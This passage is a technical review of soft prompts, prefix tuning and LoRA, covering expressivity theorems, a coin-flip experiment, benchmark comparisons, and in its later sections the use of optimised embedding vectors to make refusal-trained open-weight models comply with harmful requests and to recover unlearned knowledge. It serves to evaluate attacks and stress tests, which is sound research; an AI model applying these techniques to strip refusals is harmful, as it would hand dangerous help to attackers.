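Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove that, for a one-layer transformer whose fixed weights meet some mild conditions, there are small datasets that no soft prompt of any length can make it reproduce. The inputs in the datasets they construct share a token.

The mixing formula helps explain such cases. Suppose two texts end in the same token, so the query at the last position is the same. Then the prefix's average value is also the same for both texts, however many vectors the prefix has. If the attention outputs are 2 for one text and 4 for the other, no prefix can swap them, because raising 2 to 4 requires a prefix value above 4 and lowering 4 to 2 requires one below 2. Fine-tuning could make the swap by changing the weights.

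The same work compares prompt tuning with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small matrices added to the frozen weights. To memorise n examples in a one-layer model, a soft prompt needs at least a number of parameters proportional to n, while a number proportional to n is enough for LoRA. Both bounds grow at the same rate, so they do not show that LoRA needs fundamentally fewer parameters. For deeper models, the work gives conditions under which prompt tuning can at best memorise invertible functions, in which different inputs never share an output. Meyer and colleagues (2025) found another limit on memory, which Wang, Chen and colleagues describe as an upper bound on how much new information a model can acquire through its prompt. Yu and colleagues list this result among those for models with a single attention layer.

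Hard prompts face stricter limits. Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of queries, no transformer can be steered by hard prompts to every possible set of answers within a given error if the prompt's length grows at most polynomially with the length of the answers. In their proof, the outputs for two particular queries become more alike as the prompt gets longer. They contrast this with earlier proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset. Soft prompts are complete in this sense while hard prompts are not, though Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differ considerably. The completeness of soft prompts also depends on the model, as the failures in one-layer models show.

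Yu and colleagues show that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard, even for a task with a single query and answer. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into the search for a prompt. The proof doesn't apply to soft prompts. They also show when a hard prompt's success on sample queries carries over to new ones. In general, the number of samples has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the prompt.

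| Result | Source | Model concerned |
|---|---|---|
| One free vector can select any reply to each one-token message | Petrov and colleagues | Built for the proof |
| Soft prompts can approximate any Lipschitz function on sequences | Wang, Chauhan and colleagues | Built for the proof |
| Soft prompts can approximate any Hölder function of one point | Hsu and Lai | One layer, random weights |
| Some small datasets are out of reach for every soft prompt | Wang, Chauhan and colleagues | One layer, fixed weights under mild conditions |
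| Hard prompts cannot produce every set of answers | Yu and colleagues | Any transformer |
| A prefix leaves attention ratios unchanged in the first layer | Petrov and colleagues | Any transformer; checked on pretrained LLaMA |
| A prefix changes attention patterns in the final layer | Wang, Chen and colleagues | Pretrained chat models |

### A coin-flip experiment

None of these theorems accounts for what a model learned in training. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied this with a task simple enough to calculate the best possible predictions. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, using a transformer with one attention layer and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Each training sequence had 100 flips of one coin, whose probability of heads was a random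 number between 0 and 1. The best estimate of this probability from the flips so far is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), and the trained networks should come close to it.

They then froze the networks and looked for a six-position prefix that would prepare them for a coin with a 20% chance of heads. There are only 64 hard prompts of six flips, so they tried them all. None was good enough, because six tails lead to an estimate of 1/8, or 12.5%, and five tails with one head already lead to 25%. Six flips are also weak evidence, so the estimate keeps changing with later flips. After five tails and one head, another head raises it to 33%. A much longer hard prompt would work, since 200 heads in 1,000 flips give an estimate of 20.06% that hardly moves afterwards.

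With six free vectors at the embedding layer, both networks predicted optimally. Genewein and colleagues optimised the vectors on sequences of 50 flips, but the predictions were only slightly worse after 200. They also tried free vectors in the two-dimensional space of the raw tokens, before the embedding, but these did not reach the optimum. The gain therefore came from the 128-dimensional embedding space, where vectors can put the network into internal states that no sequence of six flips produces.

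In the second target, each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. After six heads and four tails, the sequence probably came from the 80% coin, and the optimal prediction gives heads a probability of 76%. The estimate learned in training is 58%. Soft prompts improved the predictions, but no prefix made them optimal, not even a soft prompt with 25 vectors instead of 6. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum, and so did LoRA on the transformer.

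Genewein and colleagues had predicted this failure from Bayesian theory. A network trained on all coins starts by treating every probability of heads as equally likely, and flips can only narrow this distribution to a single peak, but the new task requires two. The theory covers only real tokens, so the experiment was needed to show that soft prompts fail here as well. The result agrees with Petrov and colleagues' view that prompts bring out what a model has already learned. A refusal-trained model that can still produce the answers it declines to give would fit this view, since its task is closer to the single coin than to the pair.

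Soft prompts also made an untrained transformer predict flips quite well, for both random coins and the pair, though its predictions quickly got worse beyond 50 flips. They had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. The transformer result fits Hsu and Lai's theorem about random transformers, and it means that a successful soft prompt does not by itself prove that the model had already learned the behaviour.

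These are tiny networks with a two-symbol vocabulary, and it is uncertain whether the results carry over to language models. Genewein and colleagues give examples of predictors that a prompt can steer to any mixture of coins, including one that runs the prompt as a program. They consider such cases artificial, but note that large language models can carry out sophisticated algorithms from their context. Since nobody knows the full range of tasks implicit in a language model's training data, we often can't tell in advance whether a target resembles the single coin or the pair.

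## How close do soft prompts come to fine-tuning on ordinary tasks?

Researchers can't predict from theory which tasks suit a soft prompt, so they train one and compare its score with that of a fine-tuned copy of the same model. The results of the two best-known early studies, both from 2021, seem to conflict on how much vectors at the input layer can do.

### GPT-2 did better with vectors in every layer

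Li and Liang ran their main tests on E2E, a set of about 50,000 examples in which the model writes a description of a restaurant from a small table of facts. With GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights, prefix tuning in every layer scored 69.7 BLEU and fine-tuning all the weights scored 68.2. Training vectors only at the input layer scored 48.1 with one position, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty.

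The input-only version in this comparison had trained vectors in fewer layers and also had fewer parameters, since twenty input vectors contain 20,480 numbers and the full prefix had about 250,000. But going from ten vectors to twenty did not improve the BLEU score, so a shortage of parameters is probably not the whole explanation. Moving the trained vectors mattered much less than removing them from the later layers. When Li and Liang put them between the table and the description, still in every layer, the scores were between 66.7 and 67.9.

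They also treat the input-only scores as an upper bound on what a hard prompt could achieve, because a soft prompt can use any vector, including the embeddings of real tokens. The best possible soft prompt would do at least as well as any hard prompt, but gradient descent may not have found it.

Prefix tuning did slightly worse than fine-tuning at summarising news. With the model BART on 225,000 BBC articles, fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model scored 36.05, and one with 0.1% scored 35.05. Li and Liang suggest that the gap could be due to the larger training set, the harder task or the length of the articles, which were 17 times as long as the tables. The last explanation would fit with long inputs diluting the prefix. With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefix tuning beat fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average, and the advantage shrank as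 the data grew.

### T5 closed the gap at 11 billion parameters

Lester and colleagues trained only input-layer vectors, usually 100, for five sizes of T5 on the eight SuperGLUE tasks. The soft prompts did worse than fine-tuning in the smaller models, but the gap narrowed with size and closed at 11 billion parameters. At that size, soft prompts matched even a model fine-tuned on all eight tasks together, and a single vector was often enough for a strong result.

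Lester and colleagues may still have missed a small gap between soft prompts and fine-tuning, because they used the same development sets to choose which version of each prompt to keep and to report its score. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes this practice as common in early claims that LoRA equals full fine-tuning. With separate data for selection and scoring, and 10 to 20 repetitions, LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 points below full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

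Model size can explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. GPT-2 Medium is smaller than T5-Large, which has somewhat under 800 million parameters, and Lester and colleagues also found that input-layer vectors performed worse than fine-tuning at these sizes. They suggest that a larger model needs less of a signal to produce the behaviour.

The T5 and GPT-2 experiments differ in more than model size, though. Most SuperGLUE tasks require a short label, while E2E requires a description of about 23 words that matches the facts in a table. A soft prompt's activations can depend on the text after it in T5's encoder but not in GPT-2. The T5 prompts were also five times as long as the longest that Li and Liang tried at the input layer. The T5 experiments varied model size on its own, so they are good evidence that size matters on SuperGLUE, but they can't show that a large GPT-2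 would have written good restaurant descriptions from input vectors alone.

### Comparisons with LoRA on newer models

Most recent comparisons include LoRA and use decoder models, which are built like GPT-2 but are usually much larger. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested prefix tuning on two chat models as a baseline for their own method. Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (*PEFT-Bench*, 2025) ran seven methods on 27 datasets. Snegha A, Sen and colleagues (*Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation*, 2025) trained models on English examples and tested them in many languages. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*Look Within or Look Beyond*, 2025) included MT-Bench, which scores open-ended replies out of 10.

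| Source | Model and test | Soft prompt at input | Prefix tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, questions about dates | – | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, questions about dates | – | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 |
| Belanec and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average of 27 datasets | 50.0 | 45.9 | 80.1 | – |
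| Snegha A and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, logical inference (XNLI) in 15 languages | 60.1 | 78.7 | 74.4 | – |
| Snegha A and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, reading questions (XQUAD) in 12 languages | 33.6 | 78.1 | 74.1 | 37.7 |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, MT-Bench | – | 4.38 | 4.50 | 4.83 |

For the first two rows, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained each method on one example per class, or six examples for the questions about dates, and averaged the results over five such samples. Guessing among six answers would be right 17% of the time, so the Llama model had learned very little from its prefix. The tiny training sets probably also explain why full fine-tuning did so much worse than LoRA on that model. On DBpedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, prefix tuning reached 61.3% on Llama and 82.0% on Qwen, against about 90% for LoRA on both. These results are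 useful for comparing how the methods learn from a handful of examples, but they are weak evidence about training with plenty of data.

In *PEFT-Bench*, the model did worse after prompt tuning than with no training on 21 of the 27 datasets. Belanec and colleagues found that models trained with soft-prompt methods sometimes gave the same label to every input. The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain these poor scores, because BitFit, which trains only bias terms (constants added inside the layers), averaged 75.3 with fewer than half as many as prompt tuning.

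Training settings are a more likely cause. Belanec and colleagues used nearly the same settings for every method and say that soft prompts would probably need settings tuned for each dataset. Lester and colleagues trained their soft prompts with a learning rate 6,000 times as large as theirs. The two groups used different training algorithms, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but I wouldn't take an average of 50.0 as the limit of what a soft prompt can do. *PEFT-Factory* (2025), which presents the software behind the benchmark, reports erratic results. Prefix tuning on a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 96.3, 88.8 and 91.4 on three datasets and 0.8 on a fourth.

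Snegha A and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with prefix tuning ahead of LoRA. It stayed ahead when they gave LoRA 75.5 million trainable parameters against the prefix's 1.23 million, and on XQUAD it led at every model size from 1 to 24 billion parameters. But LoRA may have been badly trained in these experiments, which appear to have used one learning rate throughout. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that LoRA is sensitive to the learning rate. On the largest model, LoRA scored 70.2, below the untouched model's 72.6. Snegha A and colleagues also say they lacked the computing power to tune full fine-tuning properly, so its score of 37.7 is not a fair measure of the method.

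Their results for input-layer soft prompts are harder to reconcile with the T5 experiments, and suggest that a large model is not enough to make prompt tuning reliable. Llama 3.1 8B is not much smaller than T5-XXL, yet its soft prompts performed much worse than prefixes. On XQUAD, they lowered the score even in English, the language of the training examples, from 79.3 to 54.5. But on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, soft prompts beat LoRA in most languages (60.1% against 52.3% in Tamil, for example).

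On reasoning tasks, prefix tuning generally trailed LoRA across four decoder models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, according to *PEFT A2Z* (2025). LoRA can itself fall well short of full fine-tuning. Liu, Xu and colleagues report scores of 35.9% for LoRA and 47.0% for full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems with Llama-2-13B. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that soft prompts and prefixes do not directly adapt the feedforward blocks, where many researchers think models store facts. This structural difference may matter for such tasks.

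Based on these comparisons, LoRA is the safer default. Prefix tuning can compete with it under suitable settings, while soft prompts at the input layer are less reliable on decoder models. All the models tested are small by 2026 standards, so the trend that Lester and colleagues found could reappear in much larger ones.

### Training and running costs

Starting a soft prompt from real tokens helped the smaller T5 models, but it doesn't always work. Belanec and colleagues did this, and their 8-billion-parameter model still failed on many datasets. Results with prefixes depend on how many positions and layers they use. On XNLI, Snegha A and colleagues got 78.7% with ten positions in 30 of the model's 32 layers, 76.0% with twenty positions, and 74.5% when they used only 20 layers.

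Training only a few parameters can still take a lot of time and memory, because the error signal has to pass back through the whole model. Li and Liang's method took 0.2 hours for each pass over 22,000 examples, compared with 0.3 hours for fine-tuning. The scores published in *PEFT-Bench* imply that prompt tuning used about 42 gigabytes of memory and LoRA about 28, although LoRA trained 36 times as many parameters. Belanec and colleagues saw memory use spike early in soft-prompt training, which may explain the difference.

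A soft prompt also takes up room in the context, the limited stretch of text a model can process at once. A hundred vectors would fill 5% of GPT-3's 2,048 positions, but only a tiny part of the longer contexts of newer models. Each vector also passes through every layer, which adds computation. The *PEFT-Bench* efficiency scores imply that 100 vectors added roughly a third to the computation for a typical input, while prefixes added almost nothing. If the soft prompt comes first, software can avoid most of the added computation by storing and reusing its keys and values. LoRA adds no delay, as *Dual LoRA* (2025) notes.

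Soft prompts and prefixes have an advantage when one model serves many users because, as Li and Liang point out, the frozen model can process requests with different prefixes in the same batch. Lester and colleagues also used this to run five soft prompts for one task in parallel and take a majority vote, which raised the average SuperGLUE score from 90.5 to 91.3.

### Other topics, languages and models

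Soft prompts and prefixes often do comparatively well on material unlike their training data. Li and Liang trained GPT-2 Medium to describe tables from nine categories and tested it on five new ones. On the new categories, prefix tuning scored 45.6 BLEU and fine-tuning 27.7, although fine-tuning was slightly ahead on the familiar ones. With GPT-2 Large, prefix tuning's lead on the new categories was smaller, at 47.7 to 43.1.

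Lester and colleagues trained T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Prompt tuning and fine-tuning did equally well on those passages, but prompt tuning scored 12.5 points higher on textbook questions. On four other sets, prompt tuning gained little or did worse, and on DROP, which also uses Wikipedia, it scored 1.8 points lower. Freezing the weights may keep a narrow training set from overwriting what a model already knows. Li and Liang consider the cause an open question.

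These studies train new vectors for each model, so their scores don't show whether a soft prompt trained for one model would work in another. A vector made for GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 numbers and doesn't fit into T5-XXL, which expects 4,096. Even when the lengths match, two separately trained models can use the same numbers to represent different things.

### What task scores reveal about refusal and tone

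A soft prompt can score low on a task and still have a strong effect on the model. If it makes the model give every input the same label, the score is close to zero, but the prompt's vectors control the output almost completely. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured the Qwen model's activations and found that their similarity to the original state was 0.998 with LoRA and 0.82 with a prefix. The prefix had lower task scores but changed the model's internal state far more.

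In classification, the correct response depends on the input. But changing a model's tone, or getting it to comply instead of refuse, may need roughly the same push for every request, which the mixing formula suggests a prefix can easily supply. If so, benchmark scores would underestimate how well a prefix can control tone and refusal. This is an inference from the mechanism, and only tests that measure refusal or tone can confirm it.

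High scores are just as limited as evidence. SuperGLUE checks short answers to harmless questions, so a soft prompt that matches fine-tuning there could still change how the model handles dangerous requests, or fail to change it when someone wants it to. MT-Bench comes closer to measuring style. Liu, Xu and colleagues reported that a prefix raised Llama-2-7B's writing score from 3.05 to 6.35, compared with 5.50 for full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was better at role-play, scoring 6.55 against the prefix's 5.45. But these scores measure the quality of a reply, and a good reply may not have the tone the designer intended.

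Average performance also matters more to an engineer than to an attacker, who can discard the training runs that fail and keep one that succeeds. An engineer needs a method that works on most inputs without much tuning, and soft prompts have done badly at that.

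## Can a soft prompt undo refusal training in an open-weight model?

Soft prompts can make refusal-trained models comply with harmful requests, and a single soft prompt can work for many requests. Schwinn and colleagues showed this in 2024 on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their success rates approach 100% but depend heavily on what counts as a success. In a larger comparison in 2026, with a stricter judge, soft prompts had only a fairly mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

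### Why refusal training does not cover free vectors

Refusal training uses written requests, so its inputs never include free vectors. If the model still refuses a request accompanied by free vectors, it does so because what it learned from real tokens happens to generalize.

Refusal training can succeed without removing harmful knowledge, because a model can learn to decline a question it is still able to answer. In that case, an attacker only has to change how the reply begins. Schwinn and colleagues therefore optimise for an opening in which the model agrees to help, rather than for a complete harmful answer. The model then writes the rest itself, continuing from its own agreement.

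The attacker can also measure progress long before the model complies. Suppose the agreeing opening has a probability p of one in a million. Someone trying written prompts would see only refusals and couldn't tell which wording came closest. The loss, −log p, is 13.8, and its gradient gives the direction in which to change each vector. If a few adjustments raise the probability to one in ten thousand, the loss falls to 9.2, although nearly every reply would still be a refusal. Schwinn and colleagues found that replies produced at a lower loss were more often toxic, so the loss tracks the outcome to some extent.

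Real tokens can also get past refusal training. In the same experiments, a text attack with a hand-made template for each model succeeded on every request for Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. Soft prompts were much faster, taking 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average. The fastest text attack took more than 200 seconds, and GCG, which swaps tokens much as AutoPrompt does, took more than 1,300.

### The 2024 experiments

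Schwinn and colleagues tested soft prompts fitted to one request and soft prompts fitted to many. They published a preprint in February 2024 and a conference version later that year, in which they changed the test requests, the judge and some of the models. The conference version uses HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that comes with its own judge model. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

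| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | 520 harmful requests | HarmBench standard requests |
| Judge | A list of refusal phrases | HarmBench's judge model |
| Soft prompt fitted to one request, first agreeing reply | 68.5% | – |
| Soft prompt fitted to one request, any of 20 attempts | 100% | 100% |
| Shared soft prompt, tested on new requests | 93.6% (fitted on 25% of requests) | 91.6% (fitted on 50%) |
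| Fine-tuning, tested on the same new requests | 88.8% | 88.8% |

The preprint's two success rates for single requests come from the same attacks. Schwinn and colleagues had the model reply at 20 points during each optimisation. The success rate was 68.5% when they scored only the first reply in which the model agreed, and 100% when they counted a request as a success if any of the 20 replies passed.

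The main result held in the conference version, which used a better judge. Fitting a separate soft prompt to each request succeeded on every request for all five models in the main comparison and for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Two of the five had extra training to resist attacks.

An attack can undo refusal training only in a model that has had it. The Mistral model in both versions is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model. The preprint also includes Llama Guard, which was built to classify conversations as safe or unsafe rather than to chat. Llama 2 is therefore the preprint's clearest test of refusal training, and it was also the hardest model to attack with a soft prompt fitted to one request.

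The comparison with fine-tuning is less reliable than it appears in the table. Fine-tuning scores 88.8% in both versions, although the requests, the split and the judge all changed. This could be a coincidence, or the figure may have been carried over from one version to the other. Fine-tuning used 100 conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data, whereas the soft prompt was trained on requests from the same collection as the test. Schwinn and colleagues report only one fine-tuning setup, so 88.8% may not be the most that fine-tuning could achieve.

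The 93.6% for the shared soft prompt is also a favourable choice, since it comes from less than halfway through the optimisation. The last version of the soft prompt did worse, as the preprint's detailed results for Llama 2 show:

| Soft prompt and scoring | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one request, first agreeing reply | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| Fitted to one request, any of 20 attempts | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
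| Shared, tested on the requests used to fit it, last version | 79.4% | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Shared, fitted on 25% and tested on the rest, last version | 89.7% | 89.0% | 66.9% |
| Shared, fitted on 25% and tested on the rest, any attempt | 98.5% | 100% | 99.0% |

At the end of the optimisation, the best shared soft prompt was less than one percentage point ahead of fine-tuning, and the one with 20 vectors was well behind. An attacker could set aside some requests to decide when to stop optimising, and so may be able to reach a rate near 93.6%. But the experiment doesn't show that soft prompts are clearly better than fine-tuning.

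The soft prompt with 20 vectors did best on the requests used to fit it and worst on new ones, which is a sign of overfitting. The pattern doesn't always hold, though. When Schwinn and colleagues fitted the soft prompt on half of the requests, the last versions with 1, 5 and 20 vectors scored 90.8%, 67.3% and 79.6% on the other half, so 5 vectors did worse than 20.

A single shared vector scored 89.7% on requests it was not fitted to. This supports the idea that roughly the same change to the input overcomes refusal for every request. It also suggests that the content of the replies came from the model, since one vector fitted to the openings of compliant replies can hardly contain answers to hundreds of unseen questions.

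Soft prompts that undo refusal in one model don't readily transfer to others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) fits 80 vectors to make one model agree to harmful requests, then tests them unchanged on other models with embeddings of the same length, including models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It concludes that such attacks fail to transfer, while attacks made of ordinary data can succeed.

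Rounding each vector to the nearest token doesn't produce a working text attack either, but Schwinn and colleagues attached a shared soft prompt to Llama 2 and had the model write text attacks for new requests. With 200 candidates per request, the success rate was 43.6%. Without the soft prompt, the model refused to write any. A soft prompt can therefore pose some risk even to systems that accept only text.

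### What counts as a success

An attack success rate is the share of test requests for which an attack produces a reply that a judge counts as harmful. The preprint's judge counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrases typical of refusals. This method can count nonsense as a success and miss a harmful reply that includes an apology.

Some of the preprint's results look like errors of this kind. When tested on all 520 requests, the shared soft prompts for Mistral scored 97.7%, or 12 failures, whether they had 1, 5 or 20 vectors. Schwinn and colleagues also list 12 requests on which most attacks failed. Eleven concern illegal drugs, one asks how to evade taxes legally, and all 12 contain the letters "legal". If the judge's list included a phrase that matched those letters, any reply that repeated the request would have counted as a refusal. The full list isn't printed, so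 this is a guess, but it would explain why the score didn't change with the number of vectors. Mistral's score was 100% when the soft prompts were fitted to single requests and the judge model evaluated the replies.

A judge model removes the most obvious errors, but the replies can still be useless. The optimisation rewards the model for agreeing to help, but the model can then write something vague, wrong or off-topic. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the answers were correct or whether the objective makes the model invent more facts. They also generated only 100 tokens per reply, roughly a paragraph, which is too short for a full set of instructions on most subjects.

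The appendix also leaves unclear whether the model had to produce the agreeing opening on its own. It describes the judged text only as the 100 tokens that come after the request, the added vectors and that opening. Supplying the start of a reply, known as prefilling, is itself an attack. If the evaluation did this, some of the success would be due to the opening and not to the soft prompt.

Schwinn and colleagues also tried to assess the quality of the replies by measuring perplexity and toxicity. Replies under attack had lower perplexity, meaning a language model found the text more predictable. This can indicate fluency, but repetitive text is also predictable, and some starting values did produce repetitive output. A toxicity classifier gave significantly higher scores to the attacked Llama 2 and Mistral models, though not to Vicuna. The classifier responds to explicit language and often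 misses subtler harm, so it could give a low score to a polite and accurate answer to a dangerous question.

The measured success rate rises further if one success in many attempts is enough to count. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time. Attempts from one optimisation run resemble one another, so the real gain would usually be smaller. The cumulative rate is a reasonable measure for a developer who wants a model never to give a certain answer. But it overstates what an attacker gains if they can't tell which of the 20 replies is correct, as may well be the case for someone who needs the information.

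### Recovering knowledge after unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, whereas refusal training teaches the model not to share it. Schwinn and colleagues used soft prompts to test whether unlearning had removed the knowledge. They mainly tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 55 questions with short answers, trained soft prompts to make the model begin its replies with agreeing openings that did not contain the answers, and searched the replies for the correct keywords.

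| Model and method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before unlearning, one answer per question | 34.5% |
| After unlearning, one answer per question | 3.6% |
| Repeated sampling, no soft prompt | 27.8% |
| Best soft prompt, answers from the last layer only | 25.5% |
| Best soft prompt, answers from all layers | 30.9% |
| Soft prompt combined with repeated sampling | 38.2% |

With the best soft prompt, the unlearned model answered 17 questions correctly, up from 2, compared with 19 for the original model. But the original model had only one attempt per question, while the soft prompt had 100. For this result, Schwinn and colleagues also decoded a separate answer from each of the model's 32 layers by converting the residual stream at that layer into tokens. This gave up to 3,200 chances per question to produce the right keyword. They don't report how the original model would have done with as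 many chances.

Repeated sampling is the more informative comparison. Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model without a soft prompt, and 27.8% of the questions received a correct answer at least once. This is higher than the soft prompt's score with answers from the last layer, and only about two questions short of its best result. Much of the supposedly deleted knowledge was therefore accessible without attacking the embeddings. The sampling result is itself somewhat inflated, because they chose the randomness setting that scored best on the same questions.

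Individual attempts succeeded more often with the soft prompt. On average, 3.6% of the random samples were correct, compared with 9.7% of the soft-prompt replies that began with the agreeing opening. This comparison is better evidence that the vectors helped than the cumulative 30.9% is. A one-vector soft prompt fitted on a quarter of the questions reached 28.6% on the rest with answers from all layers, and 23.8% with the last layer alone. With 20 vectors, the last-layer score fell to 7.1%, so overfitting was a problem here too. Larger perturbations were associated with less fluent text and fewer correct answers.

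Schwinn and colleagues got similar results on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They trained Llama 2 on these authors and then used two methods to make it forget some of them. Soft prompts raised the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from below 0.3 to about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a third experiment, they fitted a soft prompt to help Llama 3 continue sentences from the first Harry Potter book, and the overlap on unseen sentences rose from 0.11 to 0.22. They interpret this as extraction of training data. But a soft prompt that had only learned the book's style and common names would also raise the overlap, and no control rules this out.

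A soft prompt can supply the information that it seems to recover from the model. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) fitted soft prompts directly to the correct answers. For the TOFU questions, they needed about three vectors on average, whether the model had learned the answers, had learned and then unlearned them by any of seven methods, or had never seen them. One vector was enough to make a model produce a string of 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400. The model could not have memorised a random string, so the information must have come from the soft prompt.

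The objection by Chen and colleagues applies to soft prompts fitted to the answer, but Schwinn and colleagues didn't fit theirs that way in their question-and-answer tests. A soft prompt trained only to make the model open with agreement can't easily contain a character's name. A sound audit of unlearning would keep the answers out of the optimisation and test the same soft prompts on a model that never learned the material.

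### Newer models and stronger judges

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, including base models and versions with added defences. A judge called StrongREJECT scored each reply from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and other replies score higher the more specific and convincing they are, so a model that agrees but says nothing useful scores low. The benchmark includes a later, 20-vector version of the attack by Schwinn and colleagues.

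Hossain and colleagues found that the soft prompts caused a "comparatively mild" increase in harmfulness in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while six kinds of malicious fine-tuning reached average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across all the models. This reverses the ranking in the 2024 experiments. The difference may be partly due to the judge, which scores empty agreement lower.

Unequal tuning may also explain why fine-tuning beat the soft prompt. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that did not reduce the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. They ran the soft-prompt attack with a single configuration taken from earlier work, because one run used about seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. The search over fine-tuning settings therefore used about five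 times as much computation as the soft-prompt attack. The results show that well-tuned fine-tuning beats an untuned soft prompt, but they leave open how well a tuned soft prompt would do.

The compute estimate also appears to conflict with the claim by Schwinn and colleagues that soft prompts take less compute than fine-tuning. They based that claim on one soft prompt shared by many requests. If Hossain and colleagues fitted a new soft prompt to each request, as the high estimate suggests, the two findings are compatible, because they would have repeated the fitting for every request.

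Even good judges can give the same attacks different scores. StrongREJECT has two versions, one that applies a written rubric with GPT-4o-mini and one that uses a smaller model trained to imitate the scores. Averaged over the malicious attacks on Qwen3-4B, the first gave 0.76 and the second 0.62. The score before an attack also matters. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence of the attack's effect.

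There is still little evidence on the newest models. Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but only with fine-tuning. More recently, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and Sirri, 2026) reports unsafe replies from random noise in the embeddings, without any optimisation.

### Could an attacker simply fine-tune the model?

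Someone who can attach a soft prompt to an open-weight model can usually change its weights instead. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can break a model's safety training. In *TamperBench*, each of the 21 models was vulnerable to at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74 while largely preserving its abilities. On this evidence, soft prompts add little to what a determined attacker can already do, and a developer who releases weights has to assume that refusals can be removed.

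Soft prompts have some practical advantages over fine-tuning. Optimising one needs only harmful requests and openings that agree to them, while harmful fine-tuning needs examples of harmful answers. Schwinn and colleagues report that a shared soft prompt needed considerably less memory and fewer training steps than their fine-tuning run. A soft prompt also leaves the weights intact, so it can't permanently damage the model's other abilities, as fine-tuning can. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to maximise harmfulness without regard to anything else, its score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. These advantages save an attacker effort but don't give access to anything that fine-tuning couldn't reach.

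The better argument for studying soft prompts is that they can serve as a stress test. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can use one to check whether the model can still do what it refuses to do. This can also reveal problems that fine-tuning tests miss. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* criticises two defences designed on the assumption that an attacker must introduce harmful abilities by fine-tuning. Prefilling, attacks on internal refusal directions and soft prompts do not depend on introducing abilities this way.

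A soft prompt is more informative as a stress test when it succeeds than when it fails. If a soft prompt trained only to make the model begin its answers by agreeing also produces accurate harmful answers to new requests, the model evidently still has the knowledge. A failure shows much less, because Hossain and colleagues found models on which soft prompts had a mild effect but fine-tuning had a strong one. A developer who ran only the soft-prompt test on those models would have overestimated their safety.

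## Is intervening at the input stronger than steering at a later layer?

Neither approach is always stronger. Written prompts usually beat a single steering vector at controlling harmless behaviour, although newer methods that steer every layer now match them. None of those comparisons included soft prompts. In an October 2026 test with harmful requests, Dubey and colleagues found that soft prompts beat one method that changes activations inside the model and lost to another.

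### How to compute and add a steering vector

Later-layer steering most often means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. The vector comes from pairs of examples that differ only in whether they show the wanted behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, works through the usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, for making Llama-2-7B-Chat prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. One training question offers 100 dollars after a week (answer A) or 10 dollars right now (answer B). The procedure is:

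1. Make two copies of the question, one ending in the impatient answer B and the other in the patient answer A.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the residual stream at the position of the answer letter, at the output of one chosen layer. Braun used layer 13 of the model's 32.
3. Subtract the patient activation from the impatient one.
4. Do the same for a few hundred questions and average the differences.

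If h⁺ and h⁻ are the two recorded activations, the steering vector is

s = the average of (h⁺ − h⁻) over all the questions

Subtraction removes what the two copies have in common, such as the topic, and averaging reduces whatever is peculiar to one question. To steer the model on a new question, the software adds the vector to the output of the same layer each time the model computes a token:

h → h + λ · s

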